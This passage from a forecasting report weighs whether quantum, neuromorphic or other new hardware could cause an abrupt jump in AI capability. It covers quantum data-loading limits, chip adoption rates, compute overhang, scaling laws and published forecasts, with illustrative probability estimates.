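Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared memory use on four real datasets: film reviews, gene activity in blood cells, internet newsgroup posts, and chemical compounds tested as drugs. They estimate that the quantum computer would need fewer than 60 logical qubits. Counting one qubit as one stored number, they report that conventional methods that store the whole dataset need about a million times as much memory, and the streaming methods they tested need about ten thousand times as much.

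The researchers calculated the quantum method's score conventionally, without using a quantum computer or simulating the full quantum circuits. They used the accuracy of the exact solution, which the quantum method provably approaches given enough samples. They compared this score with those of general-purpose conventional methods and left programs tailored to each dataset for later work. More advanced streaming methods improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes, but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest size.

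The conventional computer's disadvantage is also small in practice. Storing a million times 60 numbers, at four bytes each, takes 240 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Sixty logical qubits would take about 40,000 physical qubits, based on the 661 physical qubits per logical qubit extrapolated from Helios.

The advantage does grow with the data. For classification, the number of logical qubits is about

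2 log₂(*N* + 2*D*) + log₂(*s* + 1) + 4

where *N* is now the number of items, *s* is the largest number of non-zero values in any row or column, and each logarithm is rounded up. A trillion items with a trillion features and an *s* of a million would need 108 logical qubits. A conventional streaming method would need at least 4 terabytes to store one number per feature, which is still less than a third of the memory in a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs.

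Running time would be the first obstacle. If each sample took 100 quantum operations of 10 microseconds each, one pass through a trillion samples would take 32 years. Zhao and colleagues say that conventional computers with enough memory have broadly similar running times in theory and may be faster in practice. They also acknowledge that their basic formulas imply impractical numbers of samples on real datasets. In one example, a simple readout method would need around 100 million times as many passes through the data as conventional streaming. They expect the real requirement to be lower, and many of the operations could run in parallel, but no one has yet simulated the whole process.

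The method could be most useful where an experiment produces more data than anyone can store, as particle colliders do. But the quantum computer would have to process the data as it arrives, and at a millisecond per sample it would handle only a thousand samples a second.

### Replies to the proof

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) explains that running the method would require a quantum computer to accept new data in the middle of a calculation while preserving its quantum state. Most current machines run complete programs submitted in advance. Markidis therefore tried a version in which an ordinary computer first collects the samples and turns them into a finished quantum program. This gives the same answers, but the ordinary computer has to store the program, so the proved memory advantage no longer applies.

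Markidis tested this version on a DNA problem with 32 artificial sequences descended from four parents. For each sequence, the program had to find another with the same parent. In an error-free simulation, it succeeded 99% of the time using 8,192 samples, about half the number of short DNA fragments in the data. This supports the expectation that useful answers need fewer samples than the formulas suggest.

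But the quantum programs were far too long for current machines. A smaller problem with nine qubits and 1,024 samples required about a million two-qubit operations, or roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated samples reduced the total to 398,000. IBM's 2026 experiment used 2,415 two-qubit operations, and its researchers still had to discard most of the runs.

Less formal replies make similar points. The commentator amithagar describes the result as compression, not a speed-up. According to the newsletter gttp, it is a real theoretical contribution but has yet to be tested against the best practical methods or on actual hardware.

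### Learning from quantum states

A quantum computer does not have to load ordinary data if the data are already quantum states. Danaci, Patel and colleagues studied such a task in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (May 2026). Each example is a state whose amplitudes are equal in size but have a hidden pattern of plus and minus signs. The learner has to choose two positions separated by a particular offset and say whether their signs match.

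A quantum computer that has learned the offset can make the two amplitudes interfere, so that they reinforce each other if their signs match and cancel if they don't. Without noise, one copy of the state is enough. The rival approach, which measures each copy in a fixed way and analyses the results on a conventional computer, needs exponentially many copies. In one case with 30 qubits and fairly noisy states, Danaci and colleagues estimate that this approach would need at least a year of measurements, at a million a second, to come within one percentage point of the quantum method's accuracy.

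The estimates account for realistic hardware errors, but Danaci and colleagues extrapolated them from simulations of up to 22 qubits and did no experiment. They call the task "contrived" and chose it because it already had a proven quantum advantage. Preparing the states would also be difficult. The advantage is in the number of copies measured, since they allowed the conventional computer unlimited processing power. It could matter for sensors or simulators that produce quantum states, but text, images and computer code are not quantum states.

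### Large language models

None of these results would speed up the training or running of large language models. The 2026 proof covers linear methods, but a language model applies a non-linear function after each layer. Quantum operations on amplitudes are linear, so each non-linear step would take extra operations and might fail. A language model's weight matrices are also usually dense, but the fastest quantum methods need matrices that are mostly zeros.

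Training would also run into the loading and readout problems. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could train a network of ten billion weights on a trillion tokens in under two hours. A quantum computer that used only one 10-microsecond operation per token would take 116 days to go through the tokens once. If the trained weights were stored as amplitudes, reading them out would take at least ten billion runs.

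Running a model would be even less practical. For each token, an H100 serving one user fetches all eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B in 4.8 milliseconds. Loading them into a quantum computer at 10 microseconds each would take 22 hours, and the computer would probably have to reload them for every token. QRAM could avoid this, but it would need billions of quantum components.

The memory advantage looks more relevant, since memory limits the speed of language models and makes up much of the cost of AI chips. But under Holevo's bound, *n* qubits can never give back more than *n* bits of information. The 2026 method works despite this limit because its tasks need only a small summary of the data. A language model is useful partly because it can answer questions about a vast number of separate facts, so a hundred qubits could not replace its billions of weights.

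Grover's search could in principle be used to find better weights for a neural network, but each step would have to run the network, which takes billions of multiplications. Under Hoefler, Häner and Troyer's assumptions, a quadratic speedup like Grover's leaves time for less than one multiplication per step. Other researchers have proposed quantum algorithms for training neural networks and running language models. According to Zhao and colleagues, analyses of most quantum algorithms for conventional data count only the data look-ups and omit the work needed to provide them, which tends to cancel the gain.

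### Training data from quantum simulation

Quantum computers could help AI indirectly by producing training data for chemistry and materials science. Chemists already train neural networks on the results of slower calculations to predict properties of molecules. The networks inherit the errors of those calculations, which can be large when electrons interact strongly. If a quantum computer calculated these cases more accurately, the networks could learn from better examples.

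This use largely avoids the loading and readout problems because the input is a short description of a molecule and the output can be a single number, such as the molecule's energy. The networks would still train and run on conventional chips, and once trained they could make predictions for many similar molecules without the quantum computer.

The main limit would be the number of training examples a quantum computer could produce. If one simulation took a billion quantum operations at 10 microseconds each, a machine could run about 3,000 simulations a year. At a trillion operations each, it could run only three. Conventional training sets in this field can contain more than 100,000 molecules. A few thousand accurate results could still be valuable, because researchers can train a network on many fast, less accurate calculations and then correct it with a small number of more accurate ones.

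The benefit would be greatest for materials where conventional approximations fail, such as some catalysts and superconductors. A network trained this way could suddenly become much more accurate for those materials, which might count as a discontinuity in that field. But this improvement would not lower the cost of training AI systems in general.

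## From a better chip to more capable AI

Even a chip that made AI arithmetic a hundred times cheaper would take time to make AI more capable. A manufacturer has to produce it in volume, programmers have to write software for it, and researchers have to find algorithms that suit it. Developers can then train larger models or use more computation on each answer. Most of these steps take months or years, which tends to spread out an abrupt gain.

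### How long each step takes

Developing a next-generation chip usually takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how hardware shapes AI research. Hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years.

After a chip launches, production takes time to reach high volume. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, when sales peaked. These figures include the H200, a later version with more memory. Buyers then have to install the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave needed about three months to do this in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. A large training run then often lasts up to three months, and Epoch AI notes that developers may take weeks or months more to announce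 the finished model.

More than a year passed between the H100's release and the first model trained on it in Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, in November 2023. By the end of 2023, Nvidia had sold about 930,000 H100s, but the list had only one model trained on them and 72 trained on the older A100. Developers often keep their hardware secret, so the true number of models trained on H100s was probably higher. Old chips also stay in use for years. For the V100 and later designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

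A new chip from the market leader can spread quickly. In its first quarter of sales, Nvidia's B200 accounted for about a fifth of spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, and in its second, nearly half. Established rivals can also expand fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026.

AMD's MI300X had a much slower start. According to Epoch AI, it offered 1.3 times the H100's peak performance at half the price, or 2.6 times the performance per dollar, but it accounted for just under 4% of spending in 2024, its first full year of sales. AMD's production capacity may explain part of this, but many buyers also had software written for Nvidia's chips.

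Software matters more as AI systems become more complicated. SemiAnalysis describes running AI agents as a whole-system problem. The software has to send each conversation to the chips that already hold its key-value cache, move caches between chips, and store the overflow in slower memory. A new chip that excels at arithmetic would still need this software before it could compete.

### What a new chip adds to supply

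If a new chip takes a share *s* of spending and has *k* times the price-performance of its rivals, then

new compute, relative to the trend = 1 − *s* + *s* × *k*

Suppose the new chip provides 100 times as much compute per dollar (*k* = 100) and takes 1% of spending in its first year. The other 99% buys 0.99 times the compute expected from the trend, and the new chip adds as much as the whole budget would otherwise have bought. The total is 1.99 times the trend. The compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so this equals about nine months of growth. If the chip takes 10% of spending, the total is 10.9 times the trend, or about 2.6 years of growth.

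The chip would be 11.5 years ahead of a trend in which price-performance improves 49% a year. Even if all spending went to the chip in its first year, the supply of new compute would be only five years ahead of its own trend, because supply grows much faster than price-performance. Putting supply ten years ahead would require about 9,500 times as much new compute.

The next table shows a more gradual takeover, assuming that the new chip does not improve and that its rivals' price-performance grows by 49% a year.

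| Year | New chip's share of spending | New compute relative to the trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10% | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 50% | 23 | 3.4 |

Total supply alone would show three years of unusually fast growth. No single year would add as much as 18 months to the lead.

The example assumes that the new chip can do any work that competing chips can do, that total spending stays the same, and that the manufacturer passes the whole gain on to buyers. The last assumption is doubtful. If the manufacturer charged 50 times as much for the same number of chips, the chips would take half the year's budget and new compute would be only 1.5 times the trend, equal to about five months of growth at the trend rate.

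A hundredfold gain is also hard to achieve with conventional memory, which makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. If a new chip needed the same amount of memory for each operation, it would be cheaper to build by a factor of only about 1.5, even if its processors cost nothing.

The effect on all installed compute would be smaller at first. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all the compute ever sold, so doubling that year's sales raises the total by 60%. The total normally grows that much in six months.

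The jump could be much larger for one developer. In 2024, buyers spent about $108 billion on the chips that Epoch AI tracks and got the computing power of about 5.3 million H100s. A chip with 100 times the average price-performance would have supplied the same computing power for $1.1 billion. A developer that spent that much on the new chip would have had three times the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

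In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, that developer could complete a training run about 30 times as large as the one for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The larger run would equal a little over two years of growth, compared with nine months for the world's supply.

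Cheap computation could also attract more spending, which would enlarge the jump, although shortages of power or memory could limit it.

### The hardware lottery

In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a neural network to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Hooker uses this comparison to help explain why neural networks were out of favour for so long. The CPUs of the 1980s and 1990s were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Many specialised AI machines of the time were designed for programs based on logical rules, and the early neural-network chips had too few buyers to fund better versions.

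Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. For example, until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were good for logic but awkward for neural networks.

If Hooker is right, a new kind of hardware starts at a disadvantage because developers chose today's methods partly for how well they run on GPUs, and chipmakers then designed better GPUs for those methods. Running a language model is therefore a test that favours GPUs, and a neuromorphic or optical chip that only matches a GPU on it may be better than the result suggests. Hooker also cites an estimate that hardware pays off only if its use lasts more than three years, which makes it much safer for chipmakers to design for matrix multiplication than for an untested method.

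New hardware could also favour methods that researchers now neglect. One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition network meant to deal better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Another method, text diffusion, starts with noise and refines a whole passage over several rounds. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built around transformers, the standard design for language models, could leave text diffusion without efficient hardware.

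If a neglected method proved much better than current ones on the right chip, capability could rise by more than the gain in price-performance. Tests on current models would not reveal this in advance. This possibility adds uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that a jump is coming. Hooker accepts that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Some methods are neglected because they don't work very well, and even a good one would have to catch up with years of improvements to transformers.

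Researchers can also influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new platforms before the hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. Useful software could then arrive sooner after a chip's launch, but forecasters would have more warning.

### Hardware overhang

A better algorithm can spread without new factories. Hardware overhang is installed compute that a new algorithm can suddenly use. If someone found a way to train models on existing chips with a tenth of the computation, the gain would almost immediately be equivalent to 2.5 years of growth in the compute supply, while the gain from the hundredfold chip with 1% of spending is equivalent to nine months.

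A developer that has trained a model also has enough computers to run many copies of it. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so the computers that trained a network on a trillion tokens in 90 days could generate about three trillion tokens in the next 90 days. That is enough for about 7,700 copies writing 50 tokens a second continuously. The real number would be lower, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text.

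AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that the ease of copying AI systems could amplify a jump in capability but is unlikely to cause one by itself. A company can put a new audio player on millions of computers very quickly, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, copies of a new AI system would mostly replace copies of the previous one.

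A common reply to the overhang argument is that developers already use most of the hardware they have. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware gives large gains, developers should have bought a lot of it long before reaching any given level of AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. Little good hardware can be standing idle in such a market.

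However, Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. A developer with OpenAI's share could in theory get 7 to 10 times as much by renting the rest from other companies. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so this increase would equal about a year and a half of its usual growth.

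The developer would have to outbid everyone else, including companies that use AI chips to recommend videos or choose advertisements. On a smaller scale, a developer can obtain computing power from others quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

An overhang large enough to matter would therefore need an unusually large algorithmic advance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study that found the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. At that rate a tenfold saving takes 2.5 years, and developers use most of the improvements as they arrive.

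### How capability responds to compute

Pilz and colleagues describe two conversions between money and AI performance:

performance = *f*_a(*f*_h(dollars))

Hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. An improvement in either lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such improvements also let the developers with the most money achieve higher performance.

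For many developers, better hardware mainly makes existing capabilities affordable, as the falling price of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run shows. It also shortens training. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus.

Larger training runs improve performance smoothly but with diminishing returns. A well-known 2022 study of language models by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind implies that the error in predicting text, above a minimum that no model can avoid, is roughly proportional to

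1 / *C*^0.15

where *C* is the training compute. Doubling the compute reduces this excess error by 10%, and a hundredfold increase halves it. The formula assumes that developers have enough data and divide the extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. It also says nothing directly about what the model can do, and a modest fall in error can bring large improvements on practical tasks.

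Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported that scores on a mathematics contest rose fairly steadily with each multiplication of the compute used, both in training and in answering. For independent attempts with a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the chance of success is

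1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance on one attempt and *n* is the number of attempts. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts raise the chance of success to 63%. If *p* is 0.01%, they raise it only to 1%. Cheap inference therefore helps most with problems that a model can already solve occasionally and that someone can check, such as programming tasks with good tests.

Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a chip that cut the price a hundredfold would deliver between eight months and two years of ordinary progress, which is far short of a ten-year discontinuity on this metric.

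### Passing a threshold

A smooth gain can still make a task possible rather suddenly. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which improves continuously, from capabilities such as solving coding problems, which may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. One reason is that a system has many chances to fail during a long task. The table assumes that each step has the same independent chance of error and that one mistake ruins the task.

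| Chance of error at each step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |

Reducing the error from 4% to 0.5% makes the short task less than 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but the long task about 36 times as likely. For someone who needs the long task to work at least half the time, none of the first three rows would be good enough. Real systems can often notice and correct mistakes, so their success rates may rise less steeply as the error falls.

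Some tasks also have a speed threshold. If a robot has to react within a tenth of a second and its model takes three-tenths, a chip three times as fast makes the model usable. Hardware with very low delay, such as an optical processor, could therefore matter more than its price-performance suggests.

AI Impacts has an economic reply to arguments of this kind. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed a certain speed, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed early. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. By the same reasoning, developers who know an AI task is valuable will pay for enough compute to do it before that compute is cheap. The reply is much weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is, and developers often can't tell in advance what a larger model will be able to do.

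### AI systems that help to design chips

AI could shorten the time from a chip design to a more capable model. In 2020 Hooker mentioned machine learning as a possible way to make chip layout cheaper. In 2021 Google's researchers reported that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who needed months. Google has used the system for several TPUs, but other researchers disputed how the method compared with existing layout software.

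Google DeepMind published more specific results in 2025 for AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve made one important routine for training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. It also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling and suggested a simplification to a circuit in a future TPU. A 1% saving equals about nine days of progress at a rate of 49% a year. Language models have found much larger savings in quantum circuits, but ordinary chips probably have less room for improvement because engineers have been optimising them for decades.

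Using AI to design chips faster would not speed up manufacturing. If a new chip takes 30 months to develop and produce, and AI could do the 12 months of design work ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 19 months. If each generation still brought the same improvement, a 49% annual gain in price-performance would become about 86%. Forecasts based on the old rate would fall steadily further behind over several years, without any single chip standing out. New materials would probably benefit less, because researchers would still have to make and test them.

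Better chips would support better AI, which could improve the next chips. AI Impacts points out that such feedback loops are common but rarely become strong enough to dominate, so a forecast of explosive growth needs evidence about the size of each effect. AI's measured effects on hardware are still small. AI may affect software more, because language models that write code well could adapt existing programs to an unfamiliar chip. That would reduce one of the main handicaps of new hardware, so a better chip could take a larger share of spending in its first year.

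## What forecasters expect

Most long-range AI forecasts project the price of computation, and hardly any allow for a sudden break in the trend. Some forecasters expect new hardware to keep the price falling when silicon stops improving, while others expect progress to slow as it approaches a limit. Predictions about quantum computers differ much more, with dates ranging from 2029 to after 2050.

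### Kurzweil's succession of paradigms

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case that new hardware will arrive in time to sustain exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and divided them into five paradigms: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each paradigm brings exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil later added that when researchers can see a paradigm nearing its end, they feel more pressure to create the next.

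The acceleration has not continued. Nordhaus found close to yearly doubling for 1995–2006, but even AI chips now gain only 49% a year. Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular computing to be ready before then. Manufacturers now stack memory cells in layers, but processors still use silicon transistors. Five past paradigm changes are weak evidence for a law in any case, since Kurzweil chose the paradigms in hindsight and nothing guarantees that a successor will be ready.

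A new computing paradigm need not cause an abrupt jump in capability. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, an analysis of hardware's role in AI forecasts, researchers explore alternatives in parallel, and the field switches once one of them is more efficient and cheaper. If buyers switch as soon as the new hardware is slightly cheaper, price-performance moves from the old trend to the new one without a jump. A jump would occur only if something kept the new hardware off the market until it was far ahead.

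### AI Impacts on general AI

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two conditions that can produce an abrupt jump. Either the technology cannot work at all until every piece is in place, as with nuclear weapons, or so few people are working on it that one group can make several breakthroughs in a row, as with the first aeroplanes. Quantum computing fits the first condition fairly well, because error correction fails until the parts are reliable enough. Neuromorphic computing is closer to the second, because it attracts far less effort than GPUs. AI itself attracts enormous effort, so a jump there would probably require some threshold in the nature of intelligence.

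AI Impacts examined the arguments for such a threshold and found none that raised the chance of a large discontinuity above the very low rate for technology in general, but it called the question open. Its assessment was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

One argument for an abrupt jump is that humans have been far more successful than other apes despite small biological differences, so a modest increase in computing power might bring a huge increase in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, and that language and shared knowledge may explain more of our success than individual intelligence does. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, and if researchers already have it, they may lack only the hardware. AI Impacts replies that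 jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things.

A third argument is that machines would suddenly become much more valuable once they overtook people. But people vary widely in skill, and a machine can overtake them at different times on different tasks. These replies seem reasonable, though AI Impacts left a jump in hardware itself to be treated separately. When it wrote the assessment, it had also verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. Its later investigation found 15 robust ones.

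Developments since then mostly support the expectation of smooth progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at an influential forecast, finds only two kinks in the history of AI, both changes in the rate of growth. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete began growing faster around 2024.

### Smooth growth up to a ceiling

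Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report on biological anchors estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years (32% annual growth) and level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. At a steady 32%, a millionfold gain would take 50 years, so the levelling off matters mainly in the second half of the century.

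Cotra also described how a 144-fold gain could happen in 20 years. More efficient transistors would supply a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from cheaper production, as designs stayed in use longer and manufacturers spread their costs over more chips. None of these factors requires a new kind of hardware. Cotra expected technologies such as optical computing to keep prices falling in the longer run, but smoothly rather than abruptly.

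Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, expected slower growth than Cotra in a 2022 tournament. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* calculates that their median price forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling of computation per dollar every 4.1 years. Over that period, computation per dollar would grow about 80-fold at the superforecasters' rate and about 1,350-fold at Cotra's. The 17-fold difference between these two smooth trends is about as large as a sudden jump equal to seven years of progress at 49% annual growth.

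Cotra's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual gain at 200% a year. It also estimates that effective compute, which combines more computation with better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall in the price of all computation would equal less than two years of progress, so forecasters who concentrate on exotic hardware may be focusing on the wrong variable.

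Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment affects the economy, has an explicit ceiling:

growth in hardware efficiency = *g* × log(*H*max / *H*) / log(*H*max / *H*₀)

Here *H* is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware provides, *H*₀ is its starting value and *H*max is its ceiling. The underlying growth rate, *g*, starts at 27.5% a year. Doubling research spending raises *g* by about 10%, and each tenfold gain already made lowers it by about 16%.

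By default, *H* starts at 10¹⁸ and the ceiling is 10²³. If *g* stayed at 27.5%, growth would fall to 16.5% after a hundredfold gain, and hardware would improve about 79-fold in 20 years. A new technology could raise the ceiling, but a ceiling a hundred times higher would increase the 20-year gain only to about 105-fold. The model cannot represent a chip that arrives far ahead of the trend, so its smooth results are not evidence against one.

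The ceiling is also a rough estimate. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated limit of silicon's energy efficiency by the energy a dollar would buy at one cent per kilowatt-hour, then spread the result over ten years. This calculation leaves out the cost of making the chips and uses the limit for 4-bit operations, although the starting value is for 16-bit ones. Using 16 bits for both would lower the ceiling by a factor of about 16, to a value still within the model's range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

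### Quantum computers: 2029 or after 2050

The most optimistic forecasts for quantum computers come from companies. In 2021 Google set a goal of building a useful error-corrected machine by 2029. In June 2025 IBM announced plans for Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million operations, for the same year. Quantinuum also plans a fault-tolerant computer for 2029.

Outside forecasts are more cautious. In 2024 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asked 32 experts how likely it was that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist within ten years. Their average estimate was between 19% and 34%, depending on how the analysts read the ranges the experts gave. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin reported that in August 2025 the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was that quantum computers would break modern cryptography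 in 2040, with about a 20% chance of this happening before the end of 2030.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on computer design, puts application-scale machines 5 to 15 or more years away. In their April 2026 review, Katti and colleagues expect transformative benefits only in the second half of the century.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 200 logical qubits, 100 million operations | 2029 |
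| *Model-Native Computing Architecture* | Error-corrected and large enough for applications | 2031 to 2041 or later |
| Global Risk Institute's experts | Breaks RSA-2048 in a day | 19–34% chance by 2034 |
| Metaculus | Breaks modern cryptography | Median of 2040 |
| Katti and colleagues | Large energy savings on some algorithms | After 2050 |

Much of the gap comes from these definitions. Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048 needs 7 times as many logical qubits as Starling would have and at least 64 times as many operations, so IBM could meet its target and still fail the experts' test. For 2033, IBM plans a machine with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion operations, which is much closer to what codebreaking needs.

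Success looks even closer under a narrower definition. *Entangled Futures* (2026) treats quantum processors as accelerators for particular calculations, while ordinary computers manage the data and interpret the results. It notes that customers already use them this way through cloud services. This use doesn't show whether the quantum processors save anyone time or money.

Some of the disagreement is real. A company target is the date a project will finish if the plan works, while the experts gave probabilities that allow for failure. Katti and colleagues think quantum computing still needs extensive breakthroughs in error correction, manufacturing and qubit stability. Their date looks too late for codebreaking, given how far the estimated requirements have fallen, but more plausible for broad economic effects.

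Some forecasters project that quantum computers will eventually use 10,000 to a million times less energy than 2020 silicon on narrow classes of algorithms. A single range is hard to interpret because a quantum computer's advantage depends on the size of the problem.

### What the neuromorphic projection implies

Katti and colleagues expect the energy efficiency of neuromorphic and related analog hardware to improve by a factor of 10 to 100 over the next 10 to 20 years. They base these approximate figures on their own projections and published estimates. They argue on physical grounds that the energy conventional designs spend on moving data grows with roughly the cube of a system's size. If memory sits beside the processors, this energy grows with the square instead, and if memory is stacked in layers and few signals are active, it could grow with the power of 1.5. They do not derive the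 factor of 10 to 100 from these growth rates.

The projected gain would not put energy efficiency far ahead of its trend. At 34% a year, efficiency rises 19-fold in 10 years and about 350-fold in 20. Even on the most favourable reading, a hundredfold gain in 10 years, it would be less than six years ahead. The gain is also measured from a weak baseline, 28-nanometre silicon, a manufacturing process that dates from about 2011.

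The gains would matter more if ordinary chips stopped improving. Katti and colleagues estimate that the minimum energy for conventional silicon is around 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation. But a GB200 is already close to that for 4-bit operations, and the CMOS study they cite estimates an eventual limit hundreds of times lower. Katti's group also has a stake in the subject, since it develops memory devices for neuromorphic chips.

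*Model-Native Computing Architecture* says that neuromorphic hardware has already "reached deployment scale", citing a SpiNNaker2 system with about five million processor cores. Katti and colleagues think data centres are unlikely to install neuromorphic chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs in the near term. Both can be right, because a large research machine is a deployment but does not show that anyone would choose it over GPUs.

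### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several dated forecasts for both technologies have now come due.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US government panel, 2002: several logical qubits running a simple algorithm by 2012, on about 50 physical qubits | About a decade late |
| Google researchers, 2017: commercial uses for early quantum devices within five years | No clear commercial speed advantage by 2022 |
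| IBM, 2020: a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023 | Met |
| Intel, July 2019: a neuromorphic system with 100 million neurons by the end of the year | Announced in March 2020 |
| The research firm Gartner, 2020: neuromorphic chips displace GPUs as one of the main AI chips by 2025 | GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI accelerator revenue |

The developers met or nearly met their targets for the number of components. Forecasts of what the hardware would do for users came true late or proved wrong, as did HP's forecast for memristors. This is a reason to give targets for the number of qubits more weight than targets for usefulness, although five well-known examples are not a proper sample.

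*From Promise to Practice* (2026) cites the famous predictions that the world would need only a handful of computers, and suggests that they should temper today's scepticism about quantum computing. But people remember those predictions because they were so wrong, and tend to forget the optimistic ones that failed. The paper's more useful point is that GPUs had their full effect only after programmers redesigned algorithms to suit them.

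### An estimate in four parts

A forecaster can make these disagreements explicit by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

- The hardware works by a given date, here the end of 2035.
- It is more than ten years ahead of the trend on a metric that matters.
- AI workloads can use that gain.
- Manufacturers can produce it in volume quickly, here meaning that it takes a tenth of spending on AI chips within three years of launch.

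The table applies this to one new type of neuromorphic or in-memory chip, judged by the total cost of running large models, and to quantum computers, judged first by the cost of simulating materials. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Input | New chip, sceptical | New chip, optimistic | Quantum, sceptical | Quantum, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by 2035 | 30% | 80% | 5% | 34% |
| Gain above ten years | 2% | 24% | 50% | 90% |
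| AI can use it | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Volume comes quickly | 10% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| All four | 0.02% | 7.7% | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

For quantum computers, the 34% is the top of the experts' range, and the 5% reflects Katti and colleagues' later date. The figures for AI use are low because of the problems with loading data and reading out results.

The 24% for the new chip is the top of Sempere's range for how often a technology has a big discontinuity at any point in its history, so it is generous for a single decade. The 2% is a quarter of the bottom of that range, because jumps are harder on a metric that already improves quickly. The figures for AI use reflect Katti and colleagues' view that neuromorphic software is immature and the networks are hard to train.

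Production volume depends heavily on whether existing factories can make the chip. *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years to build a new factory, and assumes that costs rise more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. How fast a chip spreads also depends on who sells it. Nvidia's B200 spread much faster than AMD's MI300X.

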